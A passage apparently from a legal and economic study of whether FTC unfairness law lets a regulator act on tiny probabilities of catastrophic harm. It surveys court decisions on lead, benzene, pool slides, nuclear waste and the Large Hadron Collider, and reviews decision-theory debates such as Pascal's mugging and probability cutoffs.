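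The usual reply to the demand for measurement is that Section 5(n) does not require figures. The Commission must show that the benefits do not outweigh the injury, and it can often judge their relative size without measuring either exactly. Ambro reasoned similarly in *Wyndham*, quoting an old Supreme Court opinion on how often the law makes a person's fate depend on estimating "some matter of degree". Douglas had likewise refused to put an exact price on burns when he compared them with the cost of warning farmers. Even Wright would have accepted a rigorous qualitative analysis.

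The decision on attorneys' fees supports this reply. As Beales describes it, the Commission's reasoning contained no figures, yet anyone could follow it and look for a mistake. The critics' evidence is also limited because the FTC does not publish all its internal analysis. A bare complaint or settlement does not prove that nobody compared the costs and benefits, only that outsiders cannot check the comparison.

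How precisely the FTC needs to measure costs and benefits should depend on how close they are. If a precaution costs at most $1 million and would prevent between $10 million and $40 million of expected harm, a better estimate would not change the decision, but it could if the range were $500,000 to $3 million. Beales thought the FTC should not try to second-guess the market when costs and benefits were closely balanced, but he also insisted that it confront trade-offs between safety and money even when they were hard to measure.

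The reply works less well for very small probabilities. Most people can see that changing an obvious password is worth the trouble. But the probability of an unprecedented accident is hard to estimate even with care, so a judgment of relative size made without measurement may be little more than a guess.

### A remote disaster and a remote benefit

The difficulty is greatest when the possible harm and the possible benefit are both very large and unlikely. Suppose no safety valve is available for the industrial process, which has a one in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion accident and the same chance of leading to a discovery worth $10 trillion to consumers. The expected harm and the expected benefit are each $10 million, so they cancel out.

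If either probability could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, the expected harm could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million, and so could the expected benefit. The process could therefore leave consumers $99 million better off or $99 million worse off. If it also reduced their bills by $2 million, that would be the only figure anyone could verify, and it would hardly affect the result.

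The Commission would lose such a case even under the sliding-scale reading, because it must establish that the benefits do not outweigh the injury and it could not show which was larger. If it dismissed the discovery as speculative, the company would answer that the accident is just as speculative. The wording of Section 5(n) may even favor the company, because it requires an injury that has not yet happened to be likely but does not require the same of benefits. A regulator might reply that losing $10 trillion would harm people more than gaining $10 trillion would help them. That is a reason to give the accident extra weight, but it does not make either probability easier to estimate.

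The Commission would do better to challenge the lack of a particular precaution. Suppose a $1 million safety test would halve the chance of an accident and delay any discovery slightly, reducing its value by 1%. On the original estimates, the test would prevent $5 million of expected harm and cost $1.1 million, including $100,000 for the delay. If the discovery were ten times more likely, the total cost would rise only to $2 million, and the test would still be worthwhile. The probability of the discovery now has little effect on the result, because the test gives up only 1% of the discovery's value, but the probability of an accident still matters a great deal. With the discovery at its original probability, the test is worth its cost only if the chance of an accident without it is above about 1 in 4.5 million.

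This helps the Commission only at the second stage. Omitting the test raises the chance of an accident by one in two million, so injury from the omission is even less "likely" than an accident.

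## Tiny probabilities of great harm in other American law

The FTC's difficulty with a one in a million accident comes mostly from the word "likely" in Section 5(n). Other federal agencies have dealt with rare, uncertain or unprecedented dangers under differently worded statutes. Judges reviewing those agencies' decisions have often let a severe harm make up for a low probability, though they have usually added that some risks are too small to count.

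### Lead in gasoline

Refiners had added lead to gasoline since 1923 because it made engines more efficient. In 1970 Congress let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Three years later the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon, after its Administrator found "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children.

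Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food, and small children swallowed it in flakes of old paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell where it came from. The EPA thought up to 25% of urban children had too much lead in their blood, but could not say how much of the problem was due to gasoline. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was "probable".

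Judge J. Skelly Wright rejected both arguments in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), writing for five of the nine judges. He pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so danger does not require injury. He conceded that the dictionary defined danger by "probable" harm, but he thought that danger combined probability and severity, and that more of one could make up for less of the other. He wrote that a practice could endanger the public "by a lesser risk of a greater harm" and that the risk needed to justify regulation was "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided", which, taken literally, is the sliding-scale reading.

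Wright's main example was a 1975 case from another appeals court. The Reserve Mining Company was dumping waste with asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. There was evidence that inhaling such fibers caused cancer, but only an unproved theory that swallowing them did. The judges still held that the waste endangered health, because cancer is so serious. But because the risk was somewhat remote, they gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of ordering it to stop at once.

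In a footnote, Wright added that his principle "must be confined to reasonable limits". He cited *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), in which his court had thought the worst kind of nuclear reactor accident so improbable that the government could approve a new reactor after only minimal study of such an accident. Wright did not say what the probability was or where the limit lay.

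He did not need to, because lead poisoning was not a remote possibility. The doubt in *Ethyl* was about how much gasoline contributed to a widespread problem. Three of the four dissenters were willing to assume that the EPA had interpreted "endanger" correctly, but objected that its evidence was too weak. The decision therefore states a sliding scale clearly but does not apply it to a very small probability.

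Wright's answer to another of Ethyl's arguments matters more for a danger that has not yet caused harm. Ethyl said that plagues and storms differed from leaded gasoline because people knew from experience that they did damage. Wright replied that a new kind of threat necessarily has no past disasters, and that their absence did not show the threat was harmless. Congress had wanted the EPA to act before a disaster, even an unprecedented one.

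### Benzene in the workplace

Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court was more demanding in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could issue standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". For toxic materials, it also had to ensure, as far as feasible, that no employee would suffer a material loss of health, even after a lifetime's exposure.

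Benzene, an ingredient of motor fuels and solvents, causes leukemia at high concentrations. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had not found that anyone had developed leukemia from exposure to 10 parts per million. It was following its general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to assume that no level was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

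The Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, which fell short of a majority of the Court. He held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Before issuing a new standard, OSHA had to find that a workplace posed a significant risk and that the standard would reduce it. Stevens also cited the Senate debates, in which Senator Dominick had asked whether an early draft of the law would require employers to protect workers in Florida from mosquitoes.

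#### One in a billion and one in a thousand

Stevens gave two examples to explain "significant". If a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk "clearly could not be considered significant". If regularly breathing gasoline vapors containing benzene had a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant and try to reduce it. The second risk is a million times greater, and Stevens did not say where between them a risk becomes significant. He wrote that his requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability.

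The harm in both examples is one person's death, so they don't show whether a lower probability would be enough for a greater harm, although readers sometimes take these figures as a minimum for every kind of harm. A one in a billion chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected toll of eight deaths, and Stevens did not consider such a risk.

The figures also depend on the unit. If 250 million people each drank four glasses of Stevens's water a day, they would drink a billion glasses in total, and about one person would die each day, or about 365 a year, from a risk he called clearly insignificant. The FTC would probably count the harm across everyone exposed, since it considered all of International Harvester's tractors together and footnote 12 covers even small harms to many people.

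An industry witness in the case testified that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. If the same people worked for 45 years, that would be at most 15 deaths (2 × 45/6), or one for every 2,000 workers. This risk falls between Stevens's two examples, but is much closer to one in a thousand than to one in a billion. OSHA might have argued that the risk was significant even on the industry's figures, but it rejected the estimate and relied on its general policy. Stevens expressed no opinion on what findings the evidence could have supported.

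The examples carry less authority than the requirement they illustrate. Justice Lewis Powell joined Stevens in requiring OSHA to find a significant risk, but he did not join the part of the opinion that contains the examples, so only three justices endorsed them.

#### Proving that a risk exists

In that same part, Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. He did not require OSHA to show that any worker was more likely than not to get leukemia. A regulator who thinks there is a 60% chance that a chemical kills one worker in a thousand, and a 40% chance that it is harmless, would meet this test, although each worker has only a 0.06% chance of dying from it.

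A chemical can fail this test even though its expected harm is larger than that of one that passes. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that another chemical kills one worker in a hundred and a 90% chance that it is harmless. Each worker's overall chance of death is then 0.1% (0.10 × 0.01), which is higher than for the first chemical. Yet the second chemical fails the test, because it is probably harmless. Regulators are often in this position when experts disagree about a new danger.

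Stevens softened the requirement by letting OSHA use cautious assumptions and risk "error on the side of overprotection", as long as reputable scientists supported its approach. But he would not let OSHA replace evidence with a presumption. Industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, and OSHA's policy would have let it impose enormous costs for little or no benefit. Stevens thought a law giving the agency such power might be an unconstitutional transfer of Congress's authority. Justice William Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, would have struck down the relevant part of the statute for that reason.

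### Paralysis from swimming pool slides

The Fifth Circuit (1978) had considered a much smaller probability in *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. Congress created the commission in 1972 to protect people from dangerous products. Its safety standards had to be "reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury".

The commission's first standard covered swimming pool slides. Adults who went down headfirst, often on their first attempt, could hit the bottom of the pool and break their spines. The commission found no more than 11 cases of paralysis in six years, although Americans had more than 350,000 slides. The industry's trade association put the risk to users at about one in 10 million, less than the average person's risk of being killed by lightning.

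Aqua Slide, which had made 95% of the slides, argued that such a rare accident was a reasonable risk and that the whole standard was therefore invalid. Judge Roney did not fully accept this argument. He said that whether a risk was unreasonable depended on the severity and likelihood of the injury, compared with the burden of regulation. In an example he borrowed from a Senate report, a sharp knife may be a reasonable risk because a blunt one is useless, but a sharp knife in a child's silverware set may not be. He considered paralysis so terrible that "virtually any standard which actually promised to reduce it" would seem necessary.

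The commission lost on the main provisions because it had not shown that they would work. It required warning signs on new slides, but people already owned about ten times as many slides as the industry made in a year. The commission had not tested its signs, and a member of the trade association's committee who tested an earlier version for two days reported that few people "did more than glance" at it. The commission also recommended putting large slides in deep water, where a headfirst slider was less likely to hit the bottom but a child was more likely to drown. To keep children off, it required a chain on the ladder, which a consultant had tried on his neighbors' children in his back yard.

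Roney also worried that the signs might frighten away buyers, because they mentioned paralysis without saying how rare it was. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's staff expected the standard to cost the industry 20% of its sales over six years, but they released their economic report too late for public comment. Roney set aside the signs, the chain and the installation instructions, and left the rest of the standard in force. Judge Wisdom agreed with the result but thought it obvious that some people would heed a warning. He wrote that a safety measure has to reduce a risk, not eliminate it. The commission published a revised standard that December.

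The injuries were less improbable than "one in 10 million" suggests. Eleven cases in six years is nearly two a year. If they occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year was

1 − e^(−11/6) ≈ 0.84

or 84%. Like the tractors, the slides posed a tiny risk to each user but were likely to injure somebody. Roney acknowledged that severity could make such a risk unreasonable, but he also counted its rarity against the commission. It was hard to predict where the next accident would happen, and he thought it questionable to burden every slide owner in order to help very few people.

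### Nuclear waste and reactor accidents

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must prepare a detailed study before taking a major action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". It can skip the detailed study if a shorter assessment shows no significant effect. The law requires the agency to examine the consequences of its action, but not to choose the safest option.

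In 2010 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that power plants could safely store their used fuel for 60 years after their licenses expired. It also found "reasonable assurance" that the country would have a permanent underground repository "when necessary", although the government had just abandoned the only proposed site after 20 years of work. Four states, an Indian community and several environmental groups challenged these conclusions.

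In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), Chief Judge David Sentelle of the D.C. Circuit ruled that an agency may ignore the consequences of an event only if its probability is effectively zero. Otherwise it must consider probability and consequences together, and it may still conclude that "the overall expected harm" is insignificant. He therefore rejected the NRC's argument that it did not have to examine what a fire in a storage pool would do because it had found such a fire extremely unlikely. He ruled for the challengers, but he also rejected their argument that any risk above the "remote and speculative" level required a full study.

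The NRC had given only the probability, which is half of that calculation. A one in a million chance of a fire that would cost $100 million has an expected harm of $100. If the fire would cost $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 million, so a regulator cannot determine the expected harm from a low probability alone.

Sentelle relied on the same 1975 *Carolina* decision that Wright had used to limit his sliding scale, but he read it more narrowly. On his account, the judges in that case had accepted the government's conclusion that a reactor disaster mattered little once its consequences were discounted by their improbability. They had not let the government disregard the disaster merely because it was improbable. If he was right, *Carolina* applies expected harm and sets no minimum probability.

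The NRC also argued that leaks from the pools had done little harm in the past. Sentelle answered that this might have been due to conditions at particular sites or "even sheer luck", and that it revealed little about future leaks from older pools. He added that the agency could not, without further analysis, rely on its inspectors to prevent those leaks.

The states won a better study but did not get a ban on storing fuel. The NRC redid its analysis, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new version in 2016.

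#### More deference since 2025

Judges now give agencies considerably more freedom over these studies. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the approval of an 88-mile rail line in Utah. According to ELR's summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the justices voted eight to zero and held that the regulator did not have to study the effects of separate projects at either end of the supply chain. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) attributes the result to the view of NEPA in Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion, which calls it a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Judges must therefore give an agency "substantial deference" on what its study covers and in how much detail.

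The D.C. Circuit's July 2026 decision in *Beyond Nuclear v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* made the effect on remote disasters clearer. The NRC had concluded that severe accidents at reactors with renewed licenses would have a "small" environmental impact. It did not deny that such an accident could be terrible, but it multiplied the consequences by their probability and found the result low. Two environmental groups objected that it had not properly considered aging equipment or climate change, both of which could make accidents more likely.

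Judge Garcia upheld the study. The new estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the cautious upper limits from 1996, which the NRC had already called small. (The agency described this as a decrease of more than 10,000 percent, but the correct figure is about 99.2 percent.) Nobody had offered an estimate suggesting that age or storms could raise the risk enough to close that gap. Garcia distinguished the 2012 case because this time the NRC had examined both the likelihood of accidents and their consequences, in an appendix of more than 100 pages.

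Sentelle's requirement to consider both probability and consequences therefore still matters, but an agency that does so now has wide discretion over the details. Precision also matters less when the estimated risk is far below the limit. If the NRC had underestimated the risk fivefold, the true figure would still be about one twenty-fourth of the old limit.

### The lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider

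In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the border of France and Switzerland, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The Conflict of Laws blog post *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* describes them as a retired American radiation safety officer and a Spanish science writer. The defendants included CERN, the European organization that built the collider, and the U.S. Department of Energy, which had helped pay for it.

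That September, Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the claims against the American agencies in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). One of the men, Walter Wagner, appealed. He complained that the government had not prepared an environmental study, so the appeal involved the same statute as the nuclear cases.

He lost in the Ninth Circuit in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The three judges held that he lacked standing because he had not shown a "credible threat of harm". At most he had alleged "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear was not enough. The judges did not estimate the probability of a disaster or ask whether the size of the harm, "destruction of the earth", could make up for a low probability. They also did not consider the chance that the physicists' safety estimates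 were wrong.

The judges gave two other reasons for dismissing the appeal, so the decision should not be read as a ruling that courts ignore small chances of human extinction. CERN, not the United States, controlled the collider, so the missing American study could not have caused the danger. Wagner had also never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so an order in his favor would not have stopped the collider. The opinion is also only a few paragraphs long, and the court marked it as non-precedential.

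*Beyond Nuclear* shows that a low probability of harm does not always prevent someone from suing. The NRC considered severe reactor accidents extremely unlikely, yet Garcia held that people who lived near the plants had standing because they were exposed to the risk. Engineers understand how a reactor core can melt, and the NRC itself had studied the possibility at length. Wagner alleged a far greater harm but did not persuade the judges that the threat was credible. The important difference may have been the evidence that the danger was real, though neither court compared the two cases.

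### What the decisions have in common

| Case | Words of the statute | Probability | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethyl* (1976) | "will endanger" | "Significant", with no figure | Lead poisoning | EPA's limits upheld |
| *Aqua Slide* (1978) | "unreasonable risk of injury" | About 1 in 10 million for users | Paralysis | Signs, chain and instructions set aside |
| Benzene (1980) | "safe or healthful employment" | No finding by OSHA | Leukemia | OSHA's limit struck down |
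| *Sancho* (2010) | "significantly affecting" the environment | No figure | End of the Earth | No standing |
| *New York* (2012) | "significantly affecting" the environment | Very low for fires, with no figure | Fires, leaks, no repository | NRC told to redo its study |

The judges in *Ethyl* and *Aqua Slide* were the most willing to let severity make up for a low probability. In both cases Congress had directed an expert agency to prevent harm and had defined that task in terms of danger or risk. NEPA also requires agencies to consider future effects. Stevens accepted that OSHA could act before workers died, but because the statute used the word "safe," he asked whether the risk was significant before considering how far OSHA could go.

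Most of the decisions also left room to ignore the smallest risks, but their thresholds differed. Under NEPA, an agency may skip studying the consequences only if their probability is effectively zero. OSHA had to find a significant risk before setting its benzene standard. One explanation for the difference is the cost of acting on a false alarm. Studying a disaster that never happens wastes some time and money, whereas the benzene standard would have cost industry hundreds of millions of dollars. *Aqua Slide* has no stated minimum, but Roney demanded better evidence that a remedy would work because the risk was so remote.

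These are five decisions under four statutes, and none of the judges announced a general rule. The pattern still helps explain why a court might accept a sliding scale from the EPA but reject one from the FTC.

### How far they apply to Section 5(n)

*Ethyl* gives the FTC its best argument but also poses a serious problem for it. The EPA's Administrator had defined danger as "a significant risk of harm", nearly the wording of footnote 12. If Congress adopted that footnote when it required "substantial injury", Wright's reasoning fits the FTC's test well. He explained how a risk can be significant without being probable, and he relied on the ordinary idea of danger, not on anything peculiar to lead.

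The problem is how Wright interpreted "likely". Ethyl had argued that the word set the standard for danger in another section of the Clean Air Act, which covered emissions that cause, or are "likely to cause or to contribute to, air pollution which endangers" the public. Wright answered that "likely" described only the link between the emissions and the pollution. The pollution still had to endanger people, and it was the word "endanger" that allowed a lesser risk of a greater harm.

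Section 5(n) also covers a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" harm, but the harm must be "substantial injury", and the section does not mention practices that endanger consumers. How much Wright's opinion helps the FTC therefore depends on Ohlhausen's question in *LabMD*, which is whether a significant risk is already an injury. If it is, the two statutes work in much the same way. If the injury is the feared event itself, section 5(n) has no word like "endanger" to support a sliding scale.

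The history of the two statutes favors the companies. In 1970 the House wanted to require the EPA to make "specific findings" before it restricted a fuel additive. The final law dropped this requirement, and Wright inferred that Congress wanted the agency to be free to judge risks. Section 5(n) came out of a long effort to restrain the FTC, so a judge who looked to Congress's purpose, as Wright did, could easily reach the opposite conclusion about that agency.

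The FTC can reply that prevention is part of its job too, since its orders mostly govern future conduct. Congress could also have written Section 5(n) to require completed harm. Wright read "has an adverse effect" in another part of the Clean Air Act as requiring actual injury, whereas Section 5(n) expressly covers practices that have not yet hurt anyone. The FTC may therefore act before harm occurs, but it doesn't follow that it may act on a very low probability of harm.

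The Benzene case is closest in structure to Section 5(n), because OSHA had to find a significant risk before anyone weighed the costs of a standard. The commissioners used the phrase "significant risk" in footnote 12 in December 1980, five months after the decision, without citing the case. If they meant the same thing by it, the FTC would have to prove only that a significant risk probably existed, not that an injury was more likely than not. This is another version of the argument that risk itself is the injury, and it depends on the footnote in the same way.

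Stevens's worry about excessive power applies more strongly to the FTC. OSHA regulates workplaces, while Section 5 covers most American commerce. If any imaginable catastrophe could make a practice unfair, the FTC could challenge almost any new technology. A court that wanted to avoid this but accepted that severity matters would have good reason to adopt a mixed reading, which requires some minimum probability and considers severity above it. Stevens's examples would not supply that minimum, because a one in a million chance of a $10 trillion accident falls between them in probability and involves a much larger harm.

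The nuclear cases give the FTC a method but little legal authority. A court can require an agency to study an unlikely disaster without deciding that companies are forbidden to risk one. *Seven County* also does not exempt the FTC from *Loper Bright*, under which judges decide for themselves what a statute means. Kavanaugh told judges to defer to agencies' choices about how to conduct a study, but the dispute over "likely" is about the meaning of a statute. Wright had also said he would owe the EPA deference if he disagreed with it, but his decision does not depend on deference because he thought the EPA's interpretation was correct.

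*Sancho* is the least useful of the five to a company defending itself against the FTC. Wagner lost because, as a private plaintiff, he had to show an injury of his own and could not, and the FTC does not have to show one. A company could still borrow the idea behind the ruling. The end of the Earth is a concrete harm, but the FTC would need credible evidence that the practice could cause it, however a court reads "significant risk".

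*Aqua Slide* concerned consumer protection, and Roney considered most of what the FTC must consider. He weighed the injury against the product's cost and usefulness, and he noted that consumers who understand a risk may reasonably choose to take it. But the "unreasonable risk" standard combines all these questions in a single balance and does not separately require that injury be likely. The missing $100 valve would be an easy case under that standard, whereas under Section 5(n) the FTC would first have to show that injury was "likely".

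## Objections to expected value when the stakes are extreme

Several judges reviewing other agencies' decisions multiplied the probability of a harm by its size, or did something close to it. They did not have to explain why for ordinary risks. Philosophers and economists have long argued about whether the method still works when a harm is enormous but extremely unlikely, and their arguments bear directly on whether the unfairness test should have a minimum probability.

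### The case for expected value

A common defense of expected value, that gains and losses average out over many decisions, fails for a single catastrophic risk such as the industrial process in the earlier example. A better defense does not depend on repetition. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory article on decision theory, compares a charity that will certainly save one life with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second charity will probably save nobody, but it saves 10 lives in expectation.

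Suppose the 1,001 people whose lives are at stake could vote without knowing which of them the first charity would save. The first charity gives each person a 1 in 1,001 chance of rescue, or about 0.1%, and the second gives each person a chance of about 1%. Everyone would have reason to vote for the second, even if the choice arose only once. A regulator who wants to treat every consumer's safety as equally important could reason the same way.

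Decision theorists usually work with expected utility, which replaces dollars or lives with a measure of how good or bad each outcome is. This lets a regulator who especially dislikes very large losses give them extra weight. The extra weight makes a remote catastrophe count for more than its expected cost in dollars, which strengthens the argument for a sliding scale.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagined a robber who stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal in an alley but has forgotten his weapon. The robber asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the robber will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The robber raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents, and Pascal replies that he is even less likely to deliver such a large sum.

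The robber then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the robber will keep his promise, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the robber promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return:

expected gain = 1,000 quadrillion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) = 100 happy days

In "Pascal's Mugging," Pascal hands over his wallet because he can find no flaw in the robber's expected-value calculation. However low a probability Pascal gave that the robber would keep his promise, the robber could have promised a reward large enough to make up for it.

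A threat can exploit expected-value reasoning as well as a promise can. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) describes a stranger who demands a wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that would kill billions of people if he doesn't get it. Even if the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a billion, refusing would result in several deaths in expectation. Under the sliding-scale reading of the unfairness test, someone who wanted the FTC to ban a product could do the same by alleging a large enough disaster.

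Pascal's doubt about the 20,000 livres suggests one answer. If a claim of ten times as much harm is a hundred times less likely to be true, exaggerating reduces the expected harm. This is a sensible way to treat most threats, but probability may not always fall so fast.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give another answer in *Probing the Improbable*, where they consider the objection that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that, since there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. The FTC could dismiss an unsupported allegation on similar grounds, because it would have no more reason to think a ban would prevent a catastrophe than to think it would cause one.

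The reply doesn't work when there is some evidence that an action affects the risk. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) replaces the magician with a stranger in a pub who wants a drink. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect humanity's survival. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging in the case of AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

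### Reckless and timid rules

Pascal's problem is hard to avoid without creating another. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years of life but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

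Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has one of three defects. A reckless theory accepts every exchange in the series, and so gives up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of a larger one. A timid theory rejects some exchange that lowers the probability only slightly, no matter how large the reward becomes. A third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

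The same problem arises for harms. A practice with a 99.9% chance of killing ten people seems worse than one that will certainly kill one person, and a practice with a 99.8% chance of killing 100 seems worse still. If a regulator continues in this way, it must eventually treat a practice that is almost certainly harmless as worse than one that is certain to kill someone.

A pure sliding scale is reckless in this sense. A rule with a minimum probability is timid, so it can count a loss whose probability is just above the floor and ignore a far larger loss whose probability is just below it. Changing the floor only moves this problem to a different probability. A regulator could instead cap how bad a harm can be, but then, beyond some point, doubling the number of deaths would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of timidity especially implausible for harms, since additional years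 of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

They also find recklessness troubling. If a large enough finite harm can outweigh any certain harm, however unlikely the large harm is, then an infinite harm can too. A reckless regulator would therefore have to treat any chance of infinite suffering, however remote, as worse than every finite injury it could prevent.

Timidity is easier to defend in a statute than in a general theory of what is better or worse. A rule that bars the FTC from acting on a chance of catastrophe just below the floor does not imply that the risk is acceptable. Congress may have wanted a different agency to handle it, or may not have given any agency the necessary power, in which case a serious danger could go unaddressed.

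### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

The simplest timid rule treats every probability below a cutoff as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714, and Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton argues that people who always maximize expected utility can needlessly end up poor and near death by taking bad long shots. In 2014, the philosopher Nicholas Smith took the milder position that a rational person may ignore very small probabilities but does not have to. If Section 5(n) contains a probability floor, it is closer to Monton's rule, because the Commission could not act below it.

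Proposed cutoffs vary enormously. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Monton's cutoff is about one in a quadrillion, close to the chance that a fair coin will land tails fifty times in a row. The industrial process has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, so Buffon would ignore it and Monton would not. Monton also thinks people can reasonably choose different cutoffs, but a law has to treat companies alike.

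Risk managers use the term *de minimis* for a risk that is small enough to ignore. Martin Smith traces the term to the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The maxim does not settle whether a large harm with a tiny probability can be ignored, because such a harm is a trifle only if low probability alone is enough to make it one.

#### How to group the risks

Ignoring risks below a probability cutoff can give different answers depending on how the same danger is described. In one of Martin Smith's examples, a homeowner wants to drill into a wall. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls, half of them blue asbestos and half brown, which are equally harmful. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, the homeowner may ignore the 1 in 20,000 chance of releasing each type, but not the 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing asbestos. Expected harm does not have this problem,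 because two chances of 1 in 20,000 add up to the same expected harm as one chance of 1 in 10,000.

The way a regulator groups actions matters too. Suppose a company makes 1,000 product releases, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. If the floor is 1 in 1,000, each release alone is a hundred times too unlikely to cause a disaster, but all the releases together are nearly ten times above the floor. The total first passes it at the 101st release, which is no more dangerous than any of the others.

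*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online defense of ignoring small probabilities, discusses the more familiar example of seat belts. A single drive is extremely unlikely to be fatal, but the risk over a lifetime of driving is about 1 in 100. A driver who considered each trip separately might never wear a seat belt.

A risk can also fall below the floor because it is measured over a short period, as with the plant's yearly chance of an accident. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* makes a similar point about human extinction. If people treat extinction at each moment as a separate outcome, a simple cutoff could lead them to ignore even a high overall risk.

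Beckstead and Thomas describe a better kind of cutoff, although they do not endorse it. A regulator would rank outcomes by severity and estimate the probability of an outcome *at least* as bad as a given one. Blue and brown asbestos would then count together, and so would catastrophes on different days. But the regulator would still have to decide whether to assess one release or a thousand.

Martin Smith has another objection to cutoffs. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a tiny chance of killing somebody on the way. Few would get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery where one ticket meant death, even if the lottery had enough tickets to be safer than the drive. Smith suggests that the difference is how abnormal the death would be. A short drive kills someone only if something goes wrong, but drawing the fatal ticket is as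 normal as drawing any other. On that view, a regulator might be stricter with a company that knowingly builds a deadly gamble into its product than with one whose product is dangerous only after several safeguards fail, a distinction that a numerical floor cannot make.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

A floor is also only as useful as the estimates that a regulator compares with it. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance of a catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

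P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. The possibility of a flaw accounts for about 99.9% of the total.

The result depends on the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. If that chance were one in a million, the possibility of a flaw would add only one in a billion, and the overall probability would be about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues have therefore shown that a tiny estimate needs evidence about how reliable the argument behind it is, but not that every tiny estimate is a thousand times too low.

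Flaws are probably fairly common. One statistical study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers deserved retraction. Another study found errors, mostly in rounding or copying, in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to produce 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15 because their model left out an important reaction.

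Safety studies of particle colliders have had similar problems. One influential study of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York estimated the chance of disaster at below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers noticed that the safety case relied too heavily on the Earth's survival so far, because anyone able to study the question must live on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

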